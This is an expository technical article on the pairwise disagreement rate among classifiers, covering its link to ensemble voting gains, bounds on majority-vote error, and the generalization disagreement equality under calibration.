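# Pairwise disagreement rate as a measure of ensemble diversity, and its relation to test error

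## What the pairwise disagreement rate measures

The pairwise disagreement rate is the share of test inputs on which two separately trained classifiers predict different labels. A classifier assigns each input one label from a fixed list, and its test error is the share of inputs outside its training data that it labels wrongly. Measuring disagreement takes only the two sets of predictions, while measuring test error also takes the correct labels, which people often have to supply by hand. Researchers use the disagreement rate to judge how much a group of models will gain by voting and to estimate how often a single model is wrong.

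The first use of the pairwise disagreement rate comes from work on ensembles, which are groups of trained models, called members, whose outputs are combined into one prediction. Under majority vote, that prediction is usually the label that more members choose than any other, and *When are ensembles really effective?* (Theisen, Kim and colleagues, 2023) defines it that way. *Are Diversity Metrics Measuring Diversity?* (Kim, 2026), a study of votes among language models, counts a vote as correct only if more than half of the members are right. The two rules can give different results when there are many classes. If four of ten members choose the correct label and the other six each choose a different wrong one, the vote is right under the first rule and wrong under the second.

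Voting helps when members err on different inputs, because the members that are right can then outvote the one that is wrong. Identical members cast identical votes, so their joint prediction is the same as any one member's. Krogh and Vedelsby (1994) wrote in *Neural Network Ensembles, Cross Validation, and Active Learning* that there is "no more information to be gained from a million identical networks" than from one. Bagging creates variety by training each member on a different random resample of the training data. The members of a deep ensemble are neural networks with the same architecture and training data, and they differ only in their random starts. Opitz and Maclin (1999) nevertheless found, in a comparison of ensemble methods on 23 data sets in *Popular Ensemble Methods*, that networks differing only in their initial weights often did as well as bagging.

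### Definition and range

For two classifiers $h$ and $h'$, and a random test input $X$ with correct label $Y$, Jiang, Nagarajan and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement*, use definitions that amount to

$$\text{TestErr}(h) = \Pr[h(X) \neq Y], \qquad \text{Dis}(h,h') = \Pr[h(X) \neq h'(X)].$$

The disagreement rate $\text{Dis}$ of two classifiers is the probability that they predict different labels for the same random test input. Unlike test error, it does not depend on the correct label $Y$. For an ensemble of more than two members, the rate is the average of $\text{Dis}$ over all pairs.

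When two models predict different labels for an input, at least one is wrong, since each input has only one correct label. Their disagreement rate therefore cannot exceed the sum of their test error rates. If both models have test error $e$, the disagreement rate lies between 0, when they predict the same label everywhere, and $2e$, when they never err on the same input. If their error rates differ, the disagreement rate is at least the difference between them.

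Two models that are each wrong on 10% of inputs may disagree on anywhere from 0% to 20%. Conversely, a disagreement rate of 20% implies an average error of at least 10%, but a disagreement rate of zero implies nothing about the error, because two copies of a bad model agree on every input.

The disagreement rate also depends on which inputs are used to measure it. Ho (1998), in *The Random Subspace Method for Constructing Decision Forests*, pointed out that fully grown decision trees fit their training data without error, so any two of them agree on every training input. The same holds for any pair of interpolating models, meaning models that make no errors on their training data. Ho also warned against sampling artificial points far from the real data, where the trees' boundaries are arbitrary and agreement looks too low. The sensible choice is test inputs representative of the problem.

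### Two quantities under one name

"Disagreement" often also refers to the share of inputs on which exactly one of two models is right, called correctness disagreement here. With two classes it equals the disagreement rate, because two wrong predictions must be the same. With more classes, two models can both be wrong and still predict different labels. Only the disagreement rate includes those inputs, so it is always at least as large as correctness disagreement. Computing correctness disagreement also requires the correct labels, so it can't be used to estimate error without them.

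Older work on combining classifiers mostly counts a disagreement when one classifier is right and the other is wrong. Kuncheva and Whitaker (2003), in *Measures of Diversity in Classifier Ensembles*, use only records of right and wrong answers, and Kim follows them. Theisen et al. and Jiang et al. compare predicted labels, as does most recent work on neural networks.

The citations do not distinguish the two measures. Kuncheva and Whitaker credit correctness disagreement to a 1996 paper by David Skalak and to Ho, while *Data-Driven Logistic Regression Ensembles With Applications in Genomics* (2021) cites the same two papers for a measure defined on predicted labels. Ho's own definition uses predicted labels, with "tree agreement" being the share of inputs to which two trees assign the same class, whether or not the class is correct. The distinction mattered in Ho's work because the four data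 sets had between 3 and 26 classes. For problems with more than two classes, readers have to check the formula behind a "disagreement" figure.

### A worked example

Suppose models A and B each label 100 test inputs, choosing among ten classes, with these results:

| | B right | B wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **A right** | 80 | 8 |
| **A wrong** | 6 | 6 (same wrong label on 4, different wrong labels on 2) |

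A is wrong on 6 + 6 = 12 inputs and B on 8 + 6 = 14, so the average member error is 13%. Exactly one model is right on 8 + 6 = 14 inputs, so the correctness disagreement is 14%. The disagreement rate also counts the 2 inputs on which the models give different wrong answers, so it is 16%. Both models are wrong on 6 inputs, so the double fault is 6%.

The disagreement-error ratio (DER), which Theisen and colleagues introduced, is the mean disagreement rate divided by the average member error. Here it is 16/13, or 1.23. Their definition takes the mean over two independent draws from the ensemble, so both draws can be the same member, which never disagrees with itself. Taken literally for an ensemble of $M$ members, this multiplies the ratio by $(M-1)/M$ compared with averaging over distinct pairs, which can confuse a reader who tries to reproduce a figure. It would halve the DER to 0.62 for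 the pair above, but lower it by only 1% for 100 members.

The table also yields an exact identity. Each model's error consists of the inputs it alone gets wrong plus the inputs both get wrong. Averaging over the two models counts the shared errors in full and the unshared ones by half:

$$\text{average member error} = \text{double fault} + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\text{correctness disagreement}.$$

In the example, 6 + 14/2 = 13. Kim notes that the identity still holds when averaged over all pairs, so it applies to ensembles of any size.

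A high disagreement rate is ambiguous because, by this identity, it can come from models sharing fewer errors or from making more errors overall. Suppose a second pair of models has a double fault of 2% and a correctness disagreement of 22%. Their average error is still 13%, so the extra disagreement comes entirely from sharing fewer errors, which a vote can exploit. Now suppose a third pair has the original double fault of 6% and a correctness disagreement of 28%. Their average error is 20%, because they share as many errors as the first pair but make more errors that they don't share. Choosing the pair with the most disagreement would therefore select the models with the highest average error.

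### Related measures

Several other statistics can be computed from the same two-by-two table. The error correlation is the correlation between two models' records of right and wrong answers. Its expected value is zero if the models err independently, and it is positive if they tend to err on the same inputs. For A and B it is 0.38. Independent models with their error rates would both err on about 1.7% of inputs, whereas A and B both err on 6%. The Q-statistic also ranges from −1 to 1 and has the same sign as the correlation, but its absolute value is at least as large. For A and B it is 0.82.

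The kappa that Kuncheva and Whitaker use is one minus the ratio of the observed correctness disagreement to the level expected by chance, which is $2p(1-p)$ for two independent models with accuracy $p$. With $p = 0.87$ the chance level is 22.6%, so an observed disagreement of 14% gives a kappa of 0.38. If the average accuracy were 60%, the same 14% would give a kappa of 0.71, because the chance level would be 48%. Kappa thus adjusts for accuracy, unlike the raw disagreement rate. Researchers also compute kappa from predicted labels, so the term is ambiguous in the same way as "disagreement". Kuncheva and Whitaker compared ten such measures and doubted that they help much in building ensembles.

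Divergence measures compare the probabilities that models assign to the classes, whereas the disagreement rate compares only the predicted labels. If two models choosing between two classes give the first class probabilities of 51% and 99%, they predict the same label and count as agreeing. If they give it 51% and 49%, they count as disagreeing, even though their probabilities are almost the same. Because the disagreement rate needs only labels, it works for any model that outputs them, including one whose internals the user can't access.

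### Where the measure came from

Interest in disagreement grew out of the argument that combining networks reduces error when their errors are independent. *Neural Network Ensembles* (Hansen and Salamon, 1990) proposed combining similar networks to reduce the error that remained after tuning a single one. By the binomial distribution, if each network errs less than half the time and the networks err independently, adding networks to a majority vote steadily lowers its error. Three independent networks that are each wrong 13% of the time would produce a wrong majority on 4.6% of inputs, and eleven would do so on about 0.12%. *Prototype Selection for Composite Nearest Neighbor Classifiers* (Skalak, 1997) recounts that Hansen and Salamon acknowledged that real networks rarely err independently. This left open the question of how to measure how far networks depart from independence.

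Krogh and Vedelsby answered it for regression, where models predict a number and the ensemble's output is a weighted average. They defined the ambiguity of an ensemble as the average squared distance between its members' outputs and the ensemble's output, and proved that

$$\text{ensemble error} = \text{average member error} - \text{ambiguity},$$

with squared error throughout. Suppose two networks output 3 and 5 and the true value is 4.5. Their squared errors are 2.25 and 0.25, an average of 1.25. The ensemble outputs 4, each member lies at a squared distance of 1 from it, and its squared error is 1.25 − 1 = 0.25. The true value does not enter the ambiguity, so one can compute it from unlabelled inputs.

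Krogh and Vedelsby also used ambiguity to choose which inputs to label next. Since the ensemble's error cannot be negative, the ambiguity on an input is a lower bound on the members' average error there. They noted that low ambiguity does not imply low error. Similarly, if members predict different labels for an input, at least one of them is wrong, but agreement does not mean they are right.

Classification has no equation this simple. Average error and pairwise disagreement do not determine the error of a vote, because they leave out how often three or more members are wrong on the same input. For three members under the more-than-half rule, Kim's accounting implies that the vote's error is three times the mean double fault minus twice the share of inputs on which all three are wrong. No pairwise measure can capture that last term. For larger ensembles, theorists work with bounds.

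The disagreement rate was not yet standard in the mid-1990s. Skalak's dissertation names two measures of diversity that researchers had implemented by then. One is the probability that two members make the same error, which would be 4% for A and B. The other is a distance between each member's output and the ensemble's, in the style of Krogh and Vedelsby. Ho's tree agreement, published in 1998, is one minus the disagreement rate as Jiang et al. and Theisen et al. now define it.

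### Two uses, and two baselines for gain

The benefit of voting can be measured against the average member of the ensemble or against the best one. Theisen and colleagues use the average member. They define the ensemble improvement rate (EIR) as the average member error minus the vote's error, divided by the average member error. They divide because the raw difference is necessarily small when the members are already accurate, which would make easy and hard tasks impossible to compare. Kim uses the best member, arguing that accuracy gives no reason to run several models if one of them alone does as well.

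Comparing an ensemble with its average member and with its best member can give opposite results. Suppose three members have errors of 10%, 20% and 20%, and their vote is wrong on 12% of inputs. The average member error is 16.7%, so the EIR is 28%, a large gain, but the vote's error is two percentage points higher than the best member's. The choice of baseline matters little for a deep ensemble, whose members usually have nearly equal errors, but it matters a great deal for a mixed collection of models. Some of the conflict in the literature over whether diversity helps comes from using different baselines.

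The second use is to estimate the test error of a single model. One trains two models, counts how often they disagree on unlabelled inputs, and takes that rate as an estimate of either model's test error. Jiang and colleagues found that two training runs of one network architecture disagreed about as often as each was wrong, although the possible range of 0 to $2e$ gives no reason to expect this. They named the pattern the generalization disagreement equality (GDE). In terms of the table, the disagreement rate is the sum of the two errors, minus the double fault, minus the share of inputs on which both models give the same wrong label. For A and B that is 26 − 6 − 4 = 16, which is three points above their average error. With two classes the last two terms are equal, so disagreement matches error only if exactly half of the models' errors are shared. Kirsch and Gal (2022), in *A Note on "Assessing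 Generalization of SGD via Disagreement"*, warn that the conditions behind the equality can fail as disagreement grows, which is when an estimate of error is most needed, and that checking those conditions on new data requires labels.

High disagreement relative to error is desirable in a voting ensemble, but high disagreement as an estimate of error indicates that the models perform poorly. The two uses also conflict, because if disagreement exactly equalled error for every group of models, the DER would always be 1 and could not distinguish ensembles that gain from voting from those that do not.

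## Theory: how disagreement limits the gain from voting

When ensemble members rarely disagree, voting cannot improve much on their average error. When they disagree often relative to how often they err, voting is guaranteed to improve on that average only under an extra condition, because a majority vote can be worse than its members.

### How a vote can do worse than its members

Let $W$ be the share of members that are wrong on a random test input, $e$ the average member error, $v$ the error of the vote, and $\overline{\text{Dis}}$ the mean disagreement rate over two independent draws from the ensemble. The average of $W$ over all inputs is $e$. A label with more than half of the votes always wins, so when the vote is wrong, at least half of the members must be wrong too. Every input that the vote gets wrong therefore has $W \geq 1/2$, and

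$$v \;\leq\; \Pr[W \geq 1/2] \;\leq\; 2e.$$

Researchers call this the first-order bound because it uses only the average error. It allows an ensemble improvement rate (EIR) as low as −1, meaning that the vote's error is twice the average member's. Theisen and colleagues consider the bound almost always uninformative in practice, but they show that it can't be improved without further assumptions. For example, if 51 of 100 members are wrong on the same 10% of inputs and the other 49 never err, the vote is wrong on 10% of inputs, while the average member error is 5.1%.

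The worst-case error is lower for small ensembles. For two classes and an odd number $T$ of members, each with error $e$, *"Good" and "Bad" Diversity in Majority Vote Ensembles* (Brown and Kuncheva, 2010) gives the worst case as $e\left(1 + \frac{T-1}{T+1}\right)$, which is $1.5e$ for three members and approaches $2e as $T$ grows. If three classifiers are each wrong on 40% of inputs, their majority vote can be wrong on anywhere from 10% to 60%, depending on how their errors overlap.

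### The competence condition

Theisen and colleagues exclude the harmful cases with a condition that they call competence. An ensemble is competent if, for every $t$ between 0 and 1/2,

$$\Pr\big[W \in [t, 1/2)\big] \;\geq\; \Pr\big[W \in [1/2, 1-t]\big].$$

With $t = 0.4$, for example, the inequality compares how often 40% to 50% of the members are wrong with how often 50% to 60% are. Competence requires the majority vote to be narrowly right at least as often as it is narrowly wrong, for every $t$ used to define "narrowly". At $t = 0$ it requires most members to be right on at least half of all inputs.

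*OxEnsemble* (Rystrøm, Fu and Russell, 2026), a paper on fairness in medical image classification, describes competence as being more likely "confidently right than confidently wrong". The formula is stricter. If three members are all right on 95% of inputs and two of the three are wrong on the other 5%, the ensemble is confidently right almost all the time. But it isn't competent, because it has narrow failures and no narrow successes. Its vote is wrong on 5% of inputs, while the average member error is 3.3%.

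Theisen and colleagues prove in Theorem 1 that competent ensembles have an EIR of at least 0, so voting never does worse than the average member. The proof amounts to pairing each input on which the vote fails with a separate input on which it succeeds. If a share $u$ of the members are right on the first input, so that $W = 1-u$, competence makes it possible to choose the second so that at least a share $u$ of the members are wrong on it. Together, the two inputs add at least $(1-u) + u = 1$ to the average member's errors and exactly 1 to the vote's errors. Summed over all the pairs, the vote makes no more errors than the average member.

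The competence condition holds if members err independently and less than half the time. Rystrøm and colleagues prove a version of this for recall, the share of positive cases that a classifier detects. In their medical data, no patient group met the condition when they set the minimum recall below 50%. Theisen and colleagues checked competence on held-out labelled data for random forests, deep ensembles and Bayesian neural networks, and it held almost everywhere. The exceptions were ensembles of 25 fine-tuned BERT language models, which violated it slightly on two of seven text-classification tasks. Theisen and colleagues suggest that noise from small test sets may be the cause, although the smallest of the seven, with about 250 inputs, showed no violation. Checking competence requires correct labels, because $W$ depends on them, so someone with only unlabelled inputs has to assume it.

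The literal condition fails when exactly half of the members are wrong on some inputs, because the interval on the left is empty at $t = 1/2$. Such ties are common when the number of members is even. *How many classifiers do we need?* (Kim, Theisen and colleagues, 2024; a different Kim from the one who studied votes among language models) solves this with a weaker condition, semi-competence, which counts even splits as successes. With a fixed rule for breaking ties, semi-competence is enough for the guarantees that follow from competence.

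### Bounds on the gain

Theorem 2 of Theisen and colleagues relates the gain to the disagreement-error ratio (DER). For a competent ensemble and $K$ classes,

$$\text{DER} \;\geq\; \text{EIR} \;\geq\; \frac{2(K-1)}{K}\,\text{DER} - \frac{3K-4}{K}.$$

The upper bound takes only a few lines to prove. A member can be wrong where the vote is right only if its label differs from the vote's label, so $e - v$ is at most the probability that a random member differs from the vote. On a given input, let $p_k$ be the vote share of class $k$. A random member differs from the vote with probability $1 - \max_k p_k$, and two random members differ from each other with probability $1 - \sum_k p_k^2$. Since $\sum_k p_k^2 \leq \max_k p_k \cdot \sum_k p_k = \max_k p_k$, the average member differs from the vote no more often than from another random member. Averaging over inputs gives

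$$e - v \;\leq\; \overline{\text{Dis}},$$

and dividing by $e$ gives $\text{EIR} \leq \text{DER}$.

This half of the theorem requires neither competence nor labels. If the members of an ensemble disagree on 3% of unlabelled inputs, voting cannot lower the error by more than three percentage points, whatever the correct labels are. The true limit is often lower. With two classes, if 10% of the members dissent on an input, a random member differs from the vote with probability 10%, while two random members differ from each other with probability 18%. When most votes are this lopsided, voting can therefore lower the error by at most a little more than half the disagreement rate.

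The lower bound reuses the matching argument with squares. A failure with $W = 1-u$ and its matched success together add at least $(1-u)^2 + u^2 \geq 1/2$ to the total of $W^2$, so $v \leq 2\,\mathbb{E}[W^2]$. The quantity $\mathbb{E}[W^2]$ is the probability that two randomly drawn members are both wrong, in other words the double fault. With two classes the double fault equals $e - \tfrac12\overline{\text{Dis}}$, by the identity in the previous section. Therefore $v \leq 2e - \overline{\text{Dis}}$, and

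$$\text{EIR} \;\geq\; \text{DER} - 1.$$

With more than two classes, two members can disagree when both are wrong, and this disagreement does not count toward the gain in the proof. The general formula allows for the worst case, in which the wrong answers are spread evenly over all the wrong labels. A gain is therefore guaranteed only when the DER exceeds $(3K-4)/(2K-2)$, which is 1 for two classes, 1.25 for three, about 1.44 for ten, and close to 1.5 for very many. The DER can never exceed 2. At a DER of exactly 1, the two theorems together allow any gain from none to the removal of all errors.

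The theorem averages disagreement over all pairs of members, including each member paired with itself. Averaging over distinct pairs instead can produce a false guarantee. Suppose three competent members choose between two classes. They are all right on 40% of inputs, split two to one in favour of the right label on 30%, and split two to one in favour of the wrong label on 30%. The average member error and the vote error are both 30%, so voting gains nothing. Distinct pairs disagree on 40% of inputs, which is 1.33 times the average error, and using that ratio as the DER would wrongly imply an EIR of at least 33%. Under the theorem's definition the DER is 0.89, so the theorem does not guarantee a gain.

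The same convention caps the DER of an ensemble with $M$ members at $2(1 - 1/M)$. For three members the cap is 1.33, below the ten-class threshold of 1.44, so Theorem 2 cannot guarantee a gain for any three-member ensemble on a ten-class problem. It can guarantee a gain for five members, but only if distinct pairs disagree at more than 1.8 times the average error rate.

### Comparison with earlier bounds

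Theorem 2 belongs to a family of second-order bounds, which use how often pairs of members err together as well as how often single members err. Masegosa, Lorenzen and colleagues (2020), in *Second Order PAC-Bayesian Bounds for the Weighted Majority Vote*, proved without any competence condition that the vote's error is at most four times the mean double fault. With two classes this becomes

$$v \;\leq\; 4e - 2\,\overline{\text{Dis}},$$

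which improves on the first-order bound only when the members disagree more often than they err. Competence halves the right-hand side.

The C-bound is older. Alexandre Lacasse and colleagues derived it in 2007, and Germain, Lacasse and colleagues (2015), in *Risk Bounds for the Majority Vote*, developed it further. For two classes and $e < 1/2$ it is

$$v \;\leq\; 1 - \frac{(1-2e)^2}{1 - 2\,\overline{\text{Dis}}}.$$

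Leo Breiman's 2001 paper on random forests contains a very similar bound. Breiman then loosened it to a simpler ratio, the correlation between trees divided by the square of their strength, where strength is the average margin by which the right class leads. This ratio shows the same trade-off, since a forest does well if its trees are strong or if they err on different inputs.

The bounds differ a good deal in size. The table gives them for two classes and an average member error of 20%, with the double fault and disagreement known exactly:

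| Mean disagreement rate | DER | First-order bound | Four times the double fault | C-bound | Bound under competence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.5 | 40% | 60% | 55% | 20% |
| 24% | 1.2 | 40% | 32% | 31% | 16% |
| 32% | 1.6 | 40% | 16% | 0% | 8% |

The last row describes a very large ensemble whose members err independently. Its vote makes almost no errors, and only the C-bound is close to zero. The C-bound is always at least as tight as four times the double fault, but as the other rows show, it is often looser than the bound under competence. Theisen and colleagues compared their bound with a multi-class version of the C-bound on held-out data and found theirs tighter on every task except random forests on handwritten digits.

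Estimating the inputs to these bounds from a limited sample loosens them. The textbook *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) gives a version of the double-fault bound with a penalty that shrinks as the labelled sample grows. With 1,000 labelled inputs, equal weights fixed in advance and 95% confidence, the 32% in the middle row rises to about 49%. For two classes, one can estimate disagreement from unlabelled data, but Masegosa and colleagues note that this helps only when there is far more unlabelled than labelled data. In their tests of random forests on 16 data sets, the simple first-order bound was usually the tightest after estimation.

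Still, accounting for shared errors helped in choosing the trees' weights. When Masegosa and colleagues chose the weights that minimised the first-order bound, nearly all the weight went to a few of the best trees, and the test error of the vote rose considerably on every data set. Weights that minimised the double-fault bound stayed spread over many trees, and the test error generally did not rise. The first-order bound ignores which trees err together, so a weaker tree gains no weight for correcting the others' errors.

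Even the bound under competence can be too loose to predict anything. Kim and colleagues found that, for networks trained to classify images, both it and the C-bound lay far above the average member error, so Theorem 1 on its own was the better guarantee. To tighten the bound they replaced its constant with a measured quantity, which they call polarization:

$$\eta = \frac{\Pr[W > 1/2]}{\mathbb{E}[W^2]}.$$

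Polarization can be as high as 4 in general, but at most 2 for competent ensembles. Kim and colleagues found that it was below 4/3 in almost all the interpolating networks they tested, and they conjecture that this holds for interpolating networks generally.

If the conjecture is right, one can train three models and estimate the vote error of larger ensembles from them. With two classes, the estimate for $N$ members is $\tfrac43\left(e - \tfrac12(1 - \tfrac1N)\,\text{Dis}\right)$, where $e$ is the average error of the members and $\text{Dis}$ is the average disagreement rate over distinct pairs. If each model errs on 10% of inputs and each pair disagrees on 10%, the estimated vote error is about 8.9% with three members and 6.7% with a hundred. Such estimates came close to the true vote error on five combinations of network and image data set. They still require labels to measure the average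 error, and nobody has proved the value of 4/3.

### An exact formula for three members

None of these bounds concerns the best member of the ensemble. For three members, a short count gives the exact gain over it. Let $B$ be the best member's accuracy, $D$ the mean double fault over the three pairs, and $F$ the share of inputs that all three miss. Under the more-than-half rule the vote's error is $3D - 2F$, as noted earlier, because adding the double faults of the three pairs counts each input that exactly two members miss once, and each input that all three miss three times. The gain over the best member is therefore

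$$G = 1 - B - 3D + 2F.$$

Suppose the members err independently, with error rates of 5%, 20% and 20%. The pairs share errors on 1%, 1% and 4% of inputs, so $D$ is 2%, and $F$ is 0.2%. The vote is wrong on 5.6% of inputs, which is 63% lower than the average member error of 15% but slightly worse than the best member, even though few real ensembles have fully independent errors. Kim adds that a vote of two members can never beat the better one under this rule, because the vote is right only when both members are.

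The $F$ term can decide whether voting helps. Suppose three members choose between two classes, each is wrong on 20% of inputs, and each pair disagrees on 20% and is jointly wrong on 10%. If all three miss the same 10% of inputs and each misses a further 10% alone, $F$ is 10% and the vote is wrong on 10%. If each pair instead misses a different 10% and no input is missed by all three, $F$ is zero and the vote is wrong on 30%. Voting therefore halves the error in the first case and raises it by half in the second, even though the average error, disagreement rate and double fault are the same in both.

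With the double fault fixed, the ensemble with more complete failures does better. An input that all three members miss accounts for three shared errors, one for each pair of members, while an input that only two members miss accounts for one. Either way the vote makes one mistake, so voting works best when the shared errors fall on the same few inputs. The second ensemble has narrow failures but no narrow successes, so it is not competent and Theorem 1 does not apply to it.

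### Good and bad diversity

Brown and Kuncheva describe this difference in terms of which votes the members dissent from. Suppose there are two classes and an odd number of members. Where the vote is right, the members that dissent from it are the ones that are wrong. Where the vote is wrong, the dissenters are the ones that are right. Comparing the vote's error with the average member error on each kind of input gives

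$$v = e - \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[\text{dissenting share where the vote is right}\big]}_{\text{good diversity}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[\text{dissenting share where the vote is wrong}\big]}_{\text{bad diversity}},$$

where each expectation runs over all inputs and counts zero for the inputs outside its group. Dissent from a right vote is harmless, since the majority overrules the mistake. Dissent from a wrong vote is wasted, since a correct answer changes nothing.

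In each of the two ensembles just described, one of the three members dissents on 30% of inputs, which contributes ten percentage points of diversity. This is all good diversity in the ensemble whose vote is wrong on 10% of inputs and all bad diversity in the other. Brown and Kuncheva's extremes for three classifiers with 60% accuracy arise in the same way. The vote's error is lowest, at 10%, when every correct vote is two to one and every wrong vote is unanimous. It is highest, at 60%, when every wrong vote is two to one and every correct vote is unanimous. The proof of Theorem 1 establishes that competence is sufficient for good diversity to be at least as large as bad diversity.

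Brown and Kuncheva also simulated good and bad diversity, using classifiers that divide a two-class checkerboard pattern with random straight lines. One pool held 2,000 classifiers barely better than chance, and another held the best 2,000 of 8,000. Ensembles from the weaker pool had more of both kinds of diversity, and voting improved more on their average member, but their final error was still higher. The balance between good and bad diversity varied widely from draw to draw in ensembles of three, and became more stable as ensembles grew to as many as 1,001 members.

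### Why the effect of disagreement depends on the labels

No statistic computed from predictions alone, including the disagreement rate, can give the exact gain in classification error from voting. Suppose three members predict A, A and B for an input, so the vote is A. If the correct label is A, the average member error is 1/3 and the vote's error is 0, so voting helps. If the correct label is B, the average member error is 2/3 and the vote's error is 1, so voting hurts by the same amount. The gain would still depend on the correct label if the ensemble chose B or a third label instead. Wood, Mu and colleagues (2023) prove in *A Unified Theory of Diversity in Ensemble Learning* that this dependence holds under any rule for combining predictions. A label-free statistic can still bound the gain, or predict it under an assumption such as competence.

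The result applies only to 0-1 loss, which counts each prediction as right or wrong. In Krogh and Vedelsby's regression formula, averaging outputs of 3 and 5 gives a squared error 1 lower than the members' average, whatever the true value is. Theisen and colleagues point out that, for squared error, the EIR equals the variance of the members' outputs divided by their average error. The closest counterpart to this ratio in classification is the DER, which gives only upper and lower bounds on the EIR.

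Wood and colleagues generalise the regression case to a broad family of losses by splitting the expected error of an ensemble into parts. Bias is the error of a training procedure's central prediction, the one around which repeated training runs scatter, and variance is the amount of scatter. Leaving aside noise in the labels themselves,

$$\text{expected loss} = \text{average bias} + \text{average variance} - \text{diversity},$$

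where diversity is the members' average distance from the ensemble's output and does not depend on the labels. The equation requires a combination rule that matches the loss. For squared error the rule is the ordinary average. For cross-entropy, which penalises a classifier for giving the correct class a low probability, it is a normalised geometric mean of the predicted probabilities. Majority voting under 0-1 loss has no such equation, so Wood and colleagues define the effect of diversity there as the average member error minus the vote's error, which can be negative.

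In this decomposition, more diversity lowers the error only if bias and variance stay the same. Wood and colleagues trained two bagged ensembles on images of handwritten digits, one of networks with 20 hidden units and one of networks with 100. The small networks were much more diverse, but their ensemble was less accurate because their higher bias and variance outweighed the extra diversity.

Studies can disagree about how well diversity predicts the gain from voting because some experiments change bias and variance along with diversity. When Wood and colleagues changed only the number of members, bias and variance stayed constant, and the squared correlation between diversity measured from cross-entropy and the reduction in classification error was above 0.99. When they kept ten bagged trees and varied their depth, bias and variance changed as well, and the squared correlation fell to 0.59.

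## Theory: when two models disagree as often as they err

Retrained networks tend to disagree about as often as they err, and Jiang and colleagues attributed this to calibration. Calibration here means that if 70% of training runs predict a certain label, that label is correct 70% of the time.

The generalization disagreement equality (GDE) is a property of a training procedure on a given source of test inputs. The procedure must involve some randomness, such as the initial weights of a network, the order of the training examples or the choice of those examples. If $h$ and $h'$ are the classifiers from two independent runs, the GDE holds when

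$$\mathbb{E}[\text{Dis}(h,h')] = \mathbb{E}[\text{TestErr}(h)],$$

where both averages run over all the classifiers that the procedure could produce. A particular pair may still disagree more or less often than its members err.

### The proof for two classes

The proof sorts inputs by vote share, which here is the fraction of all possible runs that predict a given class. Take the inputs on which a share $q$ of runs predict class A and the rest predict class B. Two independent runs disagree on such an input if one predicts A and the other B, which happens with probability

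$$q(1-q) + (1-q)q = 2q(1-q).$$

The error rate depends on the correct labels. If the vote shares are calibrated, A is the correct class on a share $q$ of these inputs, and a random run gets those wrong with probability $1-q$. B is correct on the remaining $1-q$, and a random run gets those wrong with probability $q$. The total error rate is therefore $q(1-q) + (1-q)q = 2q(1-q)$, the same as the disagreement rate. Since this holds for every value of $q$, the two rates are also equal over all inputs together.

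With $q = 0.9$, for example, two runs disagree on 18% of inputs. A run errs 10% of the time on the nine-tenths of inputs where A is correct and 90% of the time on the other tenth, so its error rate is $0.9 \times 10\% + 0.1 \times 90\% = 18\%$. Within such a group, the correct labels have the same distribution as the predictions of a random run, so a run disagrees with the correct label as often as it disagrees with another run.

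The theorem of Jiang and colleagues covers any type of classifier, not only neural networks, and any source of randomness. The test inputs may even come from a different distribution than the training data, as long as the vote shares are calibrated on the test inputs.

### More than two classes, and the calibration error

With more classes, calibration can take a stricter or a looser form. Let $q_k(x)$ be the share of runs that predict class $k$ on input $x$. Class-wise calibration, the stricter form, requires that for every class $k$ and every share $q$, class $k$ is correct on a fraction $q$ of the inputs where $q_k(x) = q$. Class-aggregated calibration pools the classes and requires only that, for every $q$, the class is correct in a fraction $q$ of all input-class pairs with $q_k(x) = q$. An input with shares of 40%, 40% and 20% therefore counts twice at 40%.

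Suppose that 70% of runs predict "cat" and 30% predict "dog" on one group of photographs, and that the shares are reversed on another group of the same size. If 80% of the first group are cats but only 60% of the second are dogs, neither class is calibrated. Across both classes, however, labels predicted by 70% of runs are correct 70% of the time and labels predicted by 30% of runs are correct 30% of the time, so class-aggregated calibration holds. A random run misclassifies 38% of the first group and 46% of the second. The average is 42%, which is also the rate at which two runs disagree.

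Class-aggregated calibration is enough for the GDE with any number of classes. A random run is right on input $x$ with probability $q_Y(x)$, the share of the correct label, and two runs agree with probability $\sum_k q_k(x)^2$. Subtracting one from the other gives

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{Dis}] - \mathbb{E}[\text{TestErr}] = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_k q_k(X)\big(\mathbb{1}[Y=k] - q_k(X)\big)\Big],$$

where $\mathbb{1}[Y=k]$ is 1 if class $k$ is correct and 0 otherwise. Among all the combinations with a given share, calibration makes the average of the inner bracket zero, so the whole expression vanishes. Its sign is informative when calibration fails. Disagreement falls below error when runs tend to agree on wrong labels, and rises above it when popular labels are right even more often than their shares suggest.

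Jiang and colleagues measure departures from this condition with the class-aggregated calibration error (CACE). Let $c(q)$ be the fraction of combinations with share $q$ in which the class is correct, and $w(q)$ the average number of classes per input that have that share. Then

$$\text{CACE} = \sum_q w(q)\,\big|c(q) - q\big|,$$

with an integral in place of the sum if the shares vary continuously. In practice one groups the shares into bins, usually ten. The gap between disagreement and error is the same sum with each term multiplied by $q$ and without the absolute values. Because $q$ is at most 1, it follows that

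$$\big|\mathbb{E}[\text{Dis}] - \mathbb{E}[\text{TestErr}]\big| \;\leq\; \text{CACE}.$$

The gap between disagreement and test error is at most half the CACE, which halves the bound. Each input has one correct label, and the shares of runs predicting each label sum to 1, so the deviations $w(q)(c(q)-q)$ sum to zero over all $q$. Multiplying them by $q - \tfrac12$ instead of $q$ therefore leaves the gap unchanged, and $|q - \tfrac12| \le \tfrac12$. The factor of one half cannot be reduced, because if all runs agree on the same wrong label for every input, the gap is 1 and the CACE is 2.

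In practice the bound is loose. For groups of 100 networks trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes, the CACE was between 0.04 and 0.10, while the actual gaps were between 0.012 and 0.033. Settings with a larger CACE still had larger gaps.

Calibration is sufficient for the GDE but not necessary, because calibration errors at different vote shares can cancel. In a two-class example from Jiang and colleagues, 10% of runs predict class A on each input in one half of the data and 20% do so on each input in the other half, so the average disagreement rate is 25%. If A is correct on 25% of the first half and none of the second, the vote shares are badly calibrated, but the error rates on the two halves are 30% and 20%, which also average 25%.

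### Why easy and hard inputs do not explain it

A simpler explanation, which Preetum Nakkiran and Yamini Bansal considered when they reported the pattern in 2020, is that inputs are either easy or hard. Every run classifies easy inputs correctly and picks a label uniformly at random on hard ones. Easy inputs produce neither errors nor disagreement. With $K$ classes, a run on a hard input matches the correct label with probability $1/K$ and matches another run's label with the same probability. The probabilities of error and disagreement would therefore be equal on every input.

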